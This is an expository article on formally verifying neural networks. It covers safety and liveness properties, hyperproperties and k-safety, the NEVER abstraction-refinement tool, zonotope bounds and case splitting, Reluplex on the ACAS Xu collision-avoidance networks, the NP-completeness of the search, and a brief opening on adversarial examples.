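# Safety properties of neural networks that quantify over single inputs: confidence thresholds and local robustness

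## What a run of a network is, and what it means to hold for every run (ideas from 1977 to 2010)

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some range. Testing cannot do this, because a test set is finite and the range is usually infinite. A verification tool succeeds when it either proves the requirement or finds an input on which the network violates it. The methods and most of the vocabulary come from program verification, which computer scientists have used to prove properties of ordinary software since the 1960s.

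A *safety* property is, roughly, a requirement that something bad never happens while a program runs. "Bad" means whatever the person writing the requirement wants to forbid, whether or not it involves injury or damage. For neural networks, the two standard examples are minimum confidence (the network never classifies an input with a confidence below some threshold) and local robustness (no small change to one particular input changes the class the network gives it).

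Both examples are comparatively easy to handle because a checker can judge them one input at a time. Given a single input and what the network did with it, the checker can tell whether that input breaks the requirement. One such input refutes the claim, so proving the claim means showing that none exists.

Many sensible requirements lack this feature. For example, a lender may require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender get the same decision, but no one can tell from one applicant's file whether a network meets this requirement. To distinguish the two kinds of requirement exactly, we need to define what a network does on one input and what it means for a requirement to hold across everything the network does. Computer scientists worked out the second definition for programs between 1977 and 2010, and it applies to networks almost unchanged.

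### A small classifier

A feed-forward network sends numbers through a sequence of layers in one direction, with no loops back. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. For neuron $j$ in layer $i$, with weights $w_k$, bias $b$ and activation function $a$:

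$$\text{in}(v_{i,j}) = b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{out}(v_{i-1,k}), \qquad \text{out}(v_{i,j}) = a(\text{in}(v_{i,j}))$$

The notation follows *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024), which omits the biases for simplicity; the formula above includes them. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed afterwards. The most common activation function in the middle ("hidden") layers is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

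A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Near its end it computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$. A last layer then applies the softmax function, which turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_n}}$$

The class of an input $x$, written $\text{class}(f(x))$, is the class with the largest softmax value, and the confidence, $\text{conf}(f(x))$, is that value. The exponential function preserves order, so the class with the largest logit always has the largest softmax value. The confidence depends on the differences between the logits.

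In what follows, confidence means only the number that the softmax formula gives. Softmax values look like probabilities and the literature often calls them that, but nothing in the formula connects them to how often the network is right. A network can be 99% confident in a wrong answer.

A network small enough to work through by hand comes from Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output neuron. A second output that always equals 1 (all weights 0, bias 1) makes a two-class classifier out of it:

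$$z_A = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_B = 1$$

The formula for logit A simplifies. On the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative, so the first ReLU changes nothing. The second passes $x_1 - x_2$ through when $x_1 \geq x_2$ and gives 0 otherwise. Logit A is therefore $2x_1$ in the first case and $x_1 + x_2$ in the second, and in both cases that is the larger of the two expressions:

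$$z_A = \max(2x_1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Take the input $(0.9, 0.5)$. The hidden neurons give $0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4$ and $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so logit A is 1.8. Logit B is 1, as always. The class is A, and the confidence is

$$\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + e^{1}} \approx \frac{6.05}{6.05 + 2.72} \approx 0.69$$

With only two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 0.8 here. When the gap is zero, both classes get 0.5 and the predicted class is undefined, because neither softmax value is the largest. In 2026 Athavale and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only confidences above 0.5, which only one class can have. A fixed rule for ties, such as "choose A", would also work.

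### One input, one run

Program verifiers reason about the whole execution of a program, of which the final answer is only the last part. The record of one execution is a *trace*, or a *run*. For a network with $l$ layers, Athavale and colleagues define the run on input $x$ as the list of everything that goes into and comes out of each layer, in order:

$$\pi = \text{in}(V^1), \text{out}(V^1), \dots, \text{in}(V^l), \text{out}(V^l), \qquad \text{in}(V^1) = x$$

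Here $V^i$ stands for the $i$-th layer. The example network has four layers if the softmax counts as one, so its run on $(0.9, 0.5)$ has eight entries:

| Layer | Goes in | Comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.9, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Hidden (ReLU) | (1.4, 0.4) | (1.4, 0.4) |
| Logits | (1.8, 1) | (1.8, 1) |
| Softmax | (1.8, 1) | (0.69, 0.31) |

(The ReLU layer happens to change nothing on this input. Wherever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, the second hidden neuron receives a negative number and puts out 0.)

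The first entry of a run is the input, and the network computes each later entry from the one before it by arithmetic with fixed weights. So if the network is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance, the input determines the entire run. Two different inputs never share a run, because their runs differ in the first entry, so inputs and runs correspond one to one.

That is why the phrases "for every run" and "for every input" are interchangeable for such a network. Write $R(x)$ for the run on input $x$ and $X$ for the set of admissible inputs, and suppose that a requirement allows some runs and forbids others. Let $P$ be the set of allowed runs. Then

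$$\text{every run of the network lies in } P \iff \text{for all } x \in X: \; R(x) \in P$$

The right-hand side is a statement about inputs alone, so runs no longer need separate treatment. Athavale and colleagues make this step in one sentence, then give two examples of what they call traditional safety properties. One is the confidence threshold, $\text{conf}(f(x)) \geq \kappa$ for all $x$. The other is local robustness, which mentions two inputs, but one is a fixed reference point whose class is a constant, so only the other varies.

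Everything here depends on the network being deterministic. If a network drew random numbers as it ran, one input could have many runs, some satisfying the property and some violating it, and quantifying over inputs would no longer be enough.

### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The paper deals with programs in which several processes run at once and can interleave their steps in too many ways to test exhaustively. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove that an ordinary program never stops with a wrong answer (partial correctness) and that it does stop (termination). Lamport recalled much later that he had to generalise Floyd's two classes because many concurrent programs should never stop.

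Lamport's first example of a safety proof has a producer process that puts messages into a buffer and a consumer process that takes them out. The buffer holds at most $b$ messages, so the number of messages $n$ must satisfy $0 \leq n \leq b$ at every moment. Lamport attaches an assertion to each point of the two flowcharts, checks that the assertions hold at the start, and then checks that no single step of either process can make a true assertion false. The assertions therefore hold forever, however the steps of the two processes interleave, and they imply the bound on $n$. This kind of reasoning, called an invariance argument, doesn't require listing the interleavings.

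The same kind of argument works for a feed-forward network, with layers in place of program steps. If both inputs of the example network lie between 0 and 1, the hidden layer receives a sum between 0 and 2 and a difference between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, the two neurons lie in $[0,2]$ and $[0,1]$, so logit A lies in $[0,3]$. These three steps prove that logit A never exceeds 3 on any of the infinitely many inputs in this range. The bound is correct but loose, since logit A equals $\max(2x_1, x_1+x_2)$, which never exceeds 2 here. The argument bounds each neuron separately and does not account for the fact that the two cannot both reach their maximum on the same input.

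Lamport's definitions of 1977 were informal. The exact version in general use comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \dots$, and if a program stops, they repeat its final state forever so that its execution is infinite too. A property is a set $P$ of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every sequence $\sigma$,

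$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is an } i \text{ such that, for every infinite continuation } \beta, \;\; \sigma_i \beta \notin P$$

If an execution violates a safety property, it does so by some identifiable point, and nothing that happens afterward can repair the violation. For example, if only one process at a time may occupy a section of code and two enter it, the execution has violated that requirement at that moment, whatever they do next.

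By contrast, $P$ is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lands in $P$. Termination is a simple example. However long a program has been running, it may still stop, so no finite execution can show that the requirement has failed. Adding a deadline ("stops within a thousand steps") turns the requirement into a safety property, because a program that takes step 1,001 has violated it.

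Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains it. An execution is in $\bar{P}$ exactly when each of its finite beginnings has a continuation in $P$. Let $L$ contain every execution except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. Then an execution is in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ exactly when it is in $P$. $L$ is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation of the beginning is outside $\bar{P}$, that continuation is in $L$. Otherwise all its continuations are in $\bar{P}$, so at least one is in $P$, and $L$ contains $P$.

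Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that the definition is the right one, because "good thing" and "bad thing" are not precise notions. It reassured them that safety and liveness properties coincide with two standard notions of topology, closed sets and dense sets, once executions with a long common beginning count as close to each other. The distinction is also useful in practice, because a verifier who knows the class of a requirement knows which kind of proof to look for. Safety proofs use invariants, whereas liveness proofs need a well-foundedness argument, which shows that some quantity keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

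Every requirement on single runs of a feed-forward network is a safety property. A run has exactly $2l$ entries on every input, because the data pass through each layer once. We pad the run by repeating its last entry forever, as Alpern and Schneider do for programs that stop, and call a sequence well-formed if it has this shape. A requirement on single runs is then a set $P$ of well-formed sequences. Suppose that a run $\sigma$ is not in $P$. Any continuation of its first $2l$ entries either repeats the last entry forever, which gives $\sigma$ again, or is not well-formed. Neither is in $P$, so the violation is visible after $2l$ entries at the latest, and no continuation repairs it. The remaining case in the definition is a sequence that is not well-formed. It departs from the required shape at some finite point, and no continuation from there is in $P$.

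A liveness requirement is one that any beginning of a run can be continued to satisfy. Once all $2l$ entries are in, a run has only one well-formed continuation, so a liveness requirement has to accept every complete run. For example, "the network eventually produces an answer" holds for all feed-forward networks, trained or not, and doesn't need to be verified. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps the network can take before it answers.

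Some violations show up before the end of the run. A requirement that no hidden neuron outputs more than 1.5 can fail at the fourth entry, while a confidence threshold can't be checked until the eighth. In both cases, the number of entries to check is finite and known in advance. This argument depends on the network having no loops. If a network feeds its outputs back into itself until some stopping condition holds, its runs have no fixed length, and we can no longer take for granted that they eventually stop.

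So, at least for feed-forward networks, the word *safety* in "traditional safety property of a neural network" means only that the property applies to one run at a time.

### Requirements that no single run can break

Computer security supplied the first well-studied requirements that escape this restriction. The central one is non-interference, which concerns programs with both secret and public inputs. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) states it as the requirement that the values of the public outputs must not depend on the values of the secret inputs. An outsider who sees only the public inputs and outputs then learns nothing about the secrets.

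A program that takes a public number $p$ and a secret number $s$ and prints $p + s$ leaks the secret, because anyone who knows $p$ can subtract it from the output. In one run, $p = 5$, $s = 2$, and the output is 7. A program that ignores $s$ and always prints $p + 2$ can produce the same run, yet it leaks nothing. The same is true of every other run of the leaky program, since for each value of $s$ there is a harmless program that adds that value as a constant. So a secure program could have produced any single run of the leaky one. If non-interference were defined by which individual runs are allowed, all of these runs would have to be allowed, and the leaky program would pass.

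The leak is visible only when we compare two runs. The run with $s = 2$ and the run with $p = 5$, $s = 3$ and output 8 have the same public input but different public outputs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave requirements of this sort a general theory. (A conference version came out in 2008 and the journal printed the full paper in 2010.) They treat a system as the set $T$ of all its runs. A trace property, or single-run property, is a set $P$ of runs, and the system satisfies it if

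$$T \subseteq P$$

A hyperproperty $\mathbf{H}$ sits one level up, as a set of *sets* of runs. It lists which whole systems are acceptable, and the system satisfies it if

$$T \in \mathbf{H}$$

Any requirement on the complete behaviour of a system is a hyperproperty in this sense, more or less by definition. Single-run properties are a special case. A system satisfies a single-run property $P$ exactly when it is a subset of $P$, so the corresponding hyperproperty is the collection of all subsets of $P$. This simple form distinguishes single-run properties from other hyperproperties.

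Some hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrets. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is the requirement that the mean response time over all executions be below one second. This is not a single-run property, because a slow execution is acceptable if enough others are quick. It would be a single-run property if the mean had to be below one second within each execution. A requirement on a classifier's test accuracy also applies to its runs taken together. If a network may misclassify at most 50 of 1,000 test images, it takes 51 wrong answers to show that the requirement is violated.

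This suggests sorting hyperproperties by how many runs it takes to refute them. In 2005 Tachio Terauchi and Alex Aiken had informally defined a 2-safety property as a "property that can be refuted by observing two finite traces". Clarkson and Schneider gave an exact definition for any number $k$. A hyperproperty is $k$-safety if every violation can be proved by at most $k$ finite pieces of the system's runs, meaning that any system whose runs include continuations of those pieces also violates it. Ordinary safety is the case $k = 1$, where one partial run is enough. Non-interference for a deterministic program that always stops is 2-safety, as the example with outputs 7 and 8 shows. The accuracy requirement is 51-safety.

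Clarkson and Schneider show that their definition of 2-safety is strictly broader than Terauchi and Aiken's, which covers only deterministic programs and ignores executions that never end. The difference matters for operating systems and schedulers, but it hardly matters for a feed-forward network, which is deterministic and always finishes.

Some hyperproperties are not $k$-safety for any $k$, even among those in which something bad must never happen. Suppose a system splits a secret into $k$ shares, which together reveal it. The requirement that the system never give out all $k$ shares, across all its executions, is $k$-safety. If this must hold for every $k$ at once, no fixed number of runs is enough to show every possible violation. Other requirements cannot be refuted by any finite number of runs. For a network with infinitely many inputs, one such requirement is "at least one input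 gets class B", because even after a checker has seen a million inputs get class A, the next may still get B.

Small values of $k$ matter because verifiers can reduce $k$-safety to ordinary safety. In their 2004 paper, Barthe and colleagues join a program to a copy of itself with its variables renamed. A pair of runs of the original program then becomes one run of the joint program, so 2-safety becomes ordinary safety, but the system to verify is twice the size.

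### The union test

In practice, people usually state a requirement as a formula or an English sentence, and it is not always clear whether it is a property of single runs. The definition $T \subseteq P$ gives a simple test for this.

Suppose that two networks, with sets of runs $T_1$ and $T_2$, both satisfy a single-run property $P$. Then $T_1 \subseteq P$ and $T_2 \subseteq P$, so $T_1 \cup T_2 \subseteq P$. If every run of a third network is a run of the first or the second, then its set of runs is contained in this union, so it also satisfies $P$. Therefore, if two networks satisfy a requirement but a third network made up only of their runs violates it, the requirement is not a single-run property.

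Non-interference fails the test, as three small networks show. Each has a public input $p$, a secret input $s$ that is either 0 or 1, no hidden layer, and two logits. The first network always outputs the logits $(1, 0)$, which give class A, and the second always outputs $(0, 1)$, which give class B, so neither reveals anything about $s$. The third outputs $(1 - s,\; s)$. Its run is identical to the first network's run on the same input when $s = 0$, and to the second's when $s = 1$. Every run of the third network is therefore also a run of a network that satisfies non-interference, but the third network violates it because its class reveals the value of $s$.

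A confidence threshold passes this test. If every run of the first two networks ends with a confidence of at least $\kappa$, so does every run of the mixture, because the confidence is part of the run itself.

Passing the test does not prove that a requirement is a single-run property, although failing it proves that it is not. Consider the requirement that only finitely many inputs get class B. If two networks meet it, so does any mixture of them, because two finite sets together are still finite. But it is not a single-run property. Any particular run with class B is acceptable in a network that has no other run with class B, so a set of allowed runs would have to include all such runs, and it would then also admit the network that answers B every time. To prove that a requirement is a single-run property, someone has to write down the set $P$ of allowed runs.

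The same reasoning about unions applies when a verifier splits the input range of a single network. If a single-run property holds on the left half of the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$ and on the right half, it holds on the whole square, because each run's input lies in one half or the other. The verifier can prove the property on each half separately, and split again wherever a proof is hard. Splitting the inputs this way is not enough for a requirement on pairs of runs, because a pair with one input in each half can break the requirement even if no pair within either half does. The verifier has to split the space of pairs instead, which for the example network has four dimensions rather than two.

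## The first properties checked on trained networks, 2010 to 2017

The first properties that researchers proved about trained networks concern only the two ends of a run. Someone fixes a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and the network $f$ has to send everything in $X$ into $Y$:

$$\text{for all } x \in X: \; f(x) \in Y$$

For the example network, $X$ might be the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$, and $Y$ might be the set of outputs whose logit A is at most 2.5. Local robustness is the special case in which $X$ is the set of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of a reference input and $Y$ is the set of outputs that give the reference input's class.

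This form can also express requirements that tie the output to the input, after a small change to the network. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a benchmark in which the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller must stay within a margin of a linear function of its input. The benchmark's network has added connections that carry the inputs unchanged to the output layer, so that $Y$ can refer to both inputs and outputs. If the values of the hidden layers are carried along too, every single-run property can be written in this form.

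To prove such a claim, a verifier negates it and searches:

$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ with } f(x) \notin Y$$

If the search finds such an $x$, it is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If the search establishes that no such $x$ exists, the property is proved. Solvers report these outcomes as "satisfiable" (SAT) and "unsatisfiable" (UNSAT). The terms refer to the search for a violation, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

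### A robot arm and three hidden neurons

In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, Pulina and Tacchella (2010) reported what they believed was the first formal verification of this kind. Their network takes the six joint angles of a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm, and predicts the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It has only three hidden neurons, and they trained it on 141 examples from a simulator. In every example the tip's position was between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. They took this as the safe range and wanted to prove that the network never predicts a position outside it.

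The hidden neurons use the logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ instead of the ReLU. Solvers can't, in general, reason exactly about exponentials, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes $p$ wide and $p/4$ high, and let the neuron take any value in the box above its input. This height is enough because the slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, so the function rises by at most $p/4$ over an interval of width $p$. The resulting "abstract" network is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it can produce every output that the real one can and some that the real one can't. If the abstract network stays within the bounds, so does the real one.

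The reverse doesn't hold. The abstract network may leave the range on inputs where the real network stays inside it, and a counterexample of this sort is called spurious. Their tool, NEVER, therefore works in a loop:

1. Build the abstract network for the current $p$, starting at 0.5.
2. Ask a solver for a box of inputs on which the abstract network leaves the range. If there is none, the property is proved.
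3. Otherwise, run the real network on the midpoint of that box. If its output is out of range, the property is false.
4. Otherwise, divide $p$ by 1.1 and start again.

The network failed the check for the range ±0.35, where the tool, NEVER, found a real counterexample after eight rounds. Pulina and Tacchella then widened the range until the tool could prove the property. There was still a counterexample at ±0.55. The proof succeeded at ±0.575, in 11 rounds and about six seconds, but that range is 64% wider than the one they wanted.

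This was hard to foresee from the usual statistics. When they trained on all examples but one and predicted the one left out, the root mean square error was 2.4 cm and the largest error was 12.3 cm, which they considered very satisfactory. But on one input found by the search, the network predicted 0.484 m where the simulator gave 0.17 m, an error of 31 cm.

Starting with a fine abstraction would have been a mistake, because the solver's running time grows much faster than the abstraction's precision. To prove the same property of the same three hidden neurons over the easy range ±0.65, the solver took 0.13 seconds with $p = 0.5$, 30 seconds with $p = 0.05$ and about 27 hours with $p = 0.005$.

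Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to repair the network. They added one to the training data, with the simulator's answer as its label, and retrained. The provable range shrank to ±0.4, and after a second round to ±0.355. As a control, they repeated the first round ten times with a random input instead, and the provable ranges were between ±0.47 and ±0.6. A simulator is not always available, so the automatic version of the repair labels the new example with the network's own output. It reached ±0.45. This evidence comes from one tiny network, and they had no theory of why the repair works. In some cases, retraining with a single extra example destroyed a bound they had previously proved. A proof covers only one set of weights, so it has to be redone after any retraining.

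In their loop, a spurious counterexample makes the abstraction finer everywhere. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a more selective method, which replaces the whole network with a much smaller one and uses each spurious counterexample as a guide to which details to restore. In most of the paper's experiments, an existing verifier did significantly better with this method than without it.

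### Bounds and case splits on the example network

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so there is no curve to enclose in boxes. Over-approximation is still useful, but it loses precision, as the example network shows. Logit A never exceeds 2.5 on the square $[0,1] \times [0,1]$, since its maximum there is 2, but bounding each neuron separately gave only $[0,3]$, which is too loose to prove this.

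A *zonotope* is a more careful kind of bound, because it records which inputs each value depends on. Write the two inputs as $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5e_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5e_2$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ range freely over $[-1,1]$. The sums that go into the two hidden neurons are then

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2 \in [0,2], \qquad x_1 - x_2 = 0.5e_1 - 0.5e_2 \in [-1,1]$$

The first neuron never receives a negative number. Such a neuron is *stable*, and the zonotope represents it exactly. The second neuron is *unstable*, meaning that its input can have either sign, and no single linear expression describes what comes out. The analysis substitutes a linear expression with an extra term $e_3$, also between −1 and 1, to cover the error. In their treatment of this network, Athavale and colleagues use $0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2 + 0.5e_3 + 0.5$. Adding the two neurons gives

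$$z_A = 1.5 + 0.75e_1 + 0.25e_2 + 0.5e_3 \in [0,3]$$

So the zonotope doesn't prove the claim either. The value 3 occurs when all three terms equal 1, which corresponds to the input $(1,1)$. The real logit there is 2, so the counterexample is spurious.

A narrower error term would make the proof work here. For $t$ between −1 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(t)$ lies between $t/2$ and $t/2 + 1/2$, so $0.25e_1 - 0.25e_2 + 0.25e_3 + 0.25$ also covers the second neuron, and the bound on logit A becomes $[0, 2.5]$, which is just enough. But no straight band around the ReLU gives an upper bound below 2.5 here, so this method can't prove that logit A never exceeds 2.2, although that is also true.

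*Case splitting* removes the error altogether. The error comes entirely from the second neuron, whose behaviour depends on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$, so the verifier treats the two signs separately. Logit A is $2x_1 = 1 + e_1$ when $x_1 \geq x_2$, and $x_1 + x_2 = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$ otherwise. Neither expression has an error term or exceeds 2, so both claims follow.

A verifier is *sound* if it never calls a false property proved, and *complete* if it always reaches the right verdict. Bounds alone are sound but incomplete, because a bound may be too loose to settle the question. Adding case splits makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input through) or inactive (it outputs 0), so there are finitely many combinations, and the network is linear within each one. Linear programming, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then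 decide each case exactly. Logistic neurons can't be split into finitely many linear cases. If the largest output of Pulina and Tacchella's network exactly equaled the required bound, their loop might never end, because every abstraction could overshoot slightly.

Some tools are not sound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports UNSAT if they stay within bounds. Its developer calls these UNSAT answers "high-confidence but unsound", because a violation could lie between the samples. Kaulen and colleagues report that a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150.

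### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to networks that engineers had built for practical use in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu warns an aircraft about a nearby intruder and advises it to turn or carry on. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about storing it on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 MB.

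There is one network for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and takes five inputs:

- the distance $\rho$ to the intruder, in feet;
- the direction $\theta$ in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians;
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, relative to the aircraft's own;
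- the two speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$, in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The option with the *lowest* score is chosen, unlike in the classifiers described so far. An earlier certification effort had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this was not a proof.

Property 3 on Katz and colleagues' list says that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The input set $X$ is

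$$1500 \leq \rho \leq 1800, \quad -0.06 \leq \theta \leq 0.06, \quad \psi \geq 3.10, \quad v_{\text{own}} \geq 980, \quad v_{\text{int}} \geq 960$$

and $Y$ contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At these speeds the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second. Katz and colleagues left out three of the 45 networks, those for a previous "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the loss of vertical separation.

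The inequalities cover fewer cases than the sentence. Angles run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, and at both ends the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. The condition $\psi \geq 3.10$ includes headings just below $\pi$. It excludes headings just above $-\pi$, which are equally close to head-on, so a proof of property 3 does not apply to them.

To refute the property, a verifier must find an input in $X$ for which the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four. These inequalities must all hold at the same input, so one search is enough. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is close and approaching from the left. It fails if any of the other four scores is lower, so the search must cover four alternatives.

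The paper's algorithm, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. On the example network, a search for an input with logit A of at least 2.5 might reach the point $(1,1)$, with the second hidden neuron's input at 0 and its output at 0.5. All the linear constraints hold there and logit A is 2.5, but a ReLU with input 0 must output 0. Setting the output to 0 lowers logit A to 2. Raising the neuron's input to 0.5 instead requires lowering $x_2$ to 0.5, which also lowers logit A to 2. After five repairs of the same ReLU, Katz and colleagues' implementation splits the problem into the active and inactive cases, which is enough here to determine whether such an input exists.

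With Reluplex, many ReLUs never need a split. Katz and colleagues also tightened the bounds on every variable during the search. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, they often found that the bounds determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Among general-purpose solvers, CVC4 and Z3 answered none, Yices and MathSat answered two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three.

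Its results on some of the harder properties were as follows. The times are totals over the networks with an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved on 1, refuted on 35 | 23 hours |
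| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved on all | 7.8 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

Property 3 took about 11 minutes per network to check, on average. The counterexample that refuted property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. For property 2, the only other property refuted, they concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the requirement was stricter than necessary.

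ACAS Xu was still a regular benchmark in the 2025 competition, and all seven ranked tools entered it. The rules cap the combined time limits for a benchmark's queries at six hours. In 2017, Reluplex needed longer than that for property 3 alone, and about ten days for everything it solved. The comparison is rough because six hours is a limit rather than a measured time, tools may leave some queries unanswered, and the hardware is different (four of the seven tools ran on machines with a graphics processor). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for the whole network on the graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose, much as in the worked example above.

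### Why the search is hard in the worst case

A network with $n$ ReLUs has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, which for one ACAS Xu network is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Probably no algorithm can avoid this growth altogether, because the search is *NP-complete*. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. A fast algorithm for one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

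Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Let each variable be an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A neuron that computes $1 - x$ expresses "not". For a clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, the expression

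$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if they are all 0, so one ReLU per clause is enough. The output adds up the clauses. It equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfied, so a verifier that could quickly find an input with that output could quickly solve 3-SAT.

The argument needs inputs that are 0 or 1, and a network accepts everything in between. Katz and colleagues added a small construction to force each input close to one end or the other, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with

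$$\max(0,\; \tfrac12 - x) + \max(0,\; x - \tfrac12) - \tfrac12$$

The first two terms add up to the distance between $x$ and ½, so the whole expression is 0 only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Requiring it to be 0 repairs the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the 2017 proof, which argues that the search belongs to NP, although the claim itself was right. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the short proof, since running the network once is enough to check it. But an input consists of real numbers, and their argument didn't limit how many digits these could need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are active as the short proof. Given the list, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly determines whether a suitable input exists. An expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also supplies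 the missing limit on the size of the input.

Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for simple networks, such as those with a single hidden layer and a single output, or those whose weights and biases all come from three values, one positive, one negative and 0. Limiting the number of ReLUs makes the problem easier, because a fixed number of them leaves only a fixed number of linear programs to solve. But 300 ReLUs can leave as many as 2^300 linear programs, which is too many to solve one by one.

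NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a given query on a trained network may still be quick. For property 3, Reluplex made 52,080 case splits across 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. Difficulty depends on the size of the input set $X$ as well as the size of the network, because a smaller $X$ leaves fewer ReLUs unstable. Property 3 confines the intruder to a small patch of sky, whereas property 7, on which Reluplex ran out of time, allows it to be almost anywhere. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) reports similar results for a method that adds a linear approximation of the whole network to the search. The method considerably extended what could be verified, but it still tended to time out on difficult properties of a network that reads handwritten digits.

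A "violated" answer is also easier for an outsider to check than a "proved" one. When tools in the competition disagree about a property, the organisers accept "violated" only if the tool supplies an input on which the network breaks the requirement. There is no comparably quick check for "proved". Katz and colleagues showed that the Reluplex algorithm is sound, but their program used rounded arithmetic, which put the program's soundness in some doubt. They left it to future work to produce proofs that another program could check.

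## Local robustness since 2013

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that they could make image classifiers fail by changing a correctly classified image so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Researchers call such altered inputs *adversarial examples*. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) mentions traffic sign recognition and face recognition as applications where adversarial examples are a safety concern.

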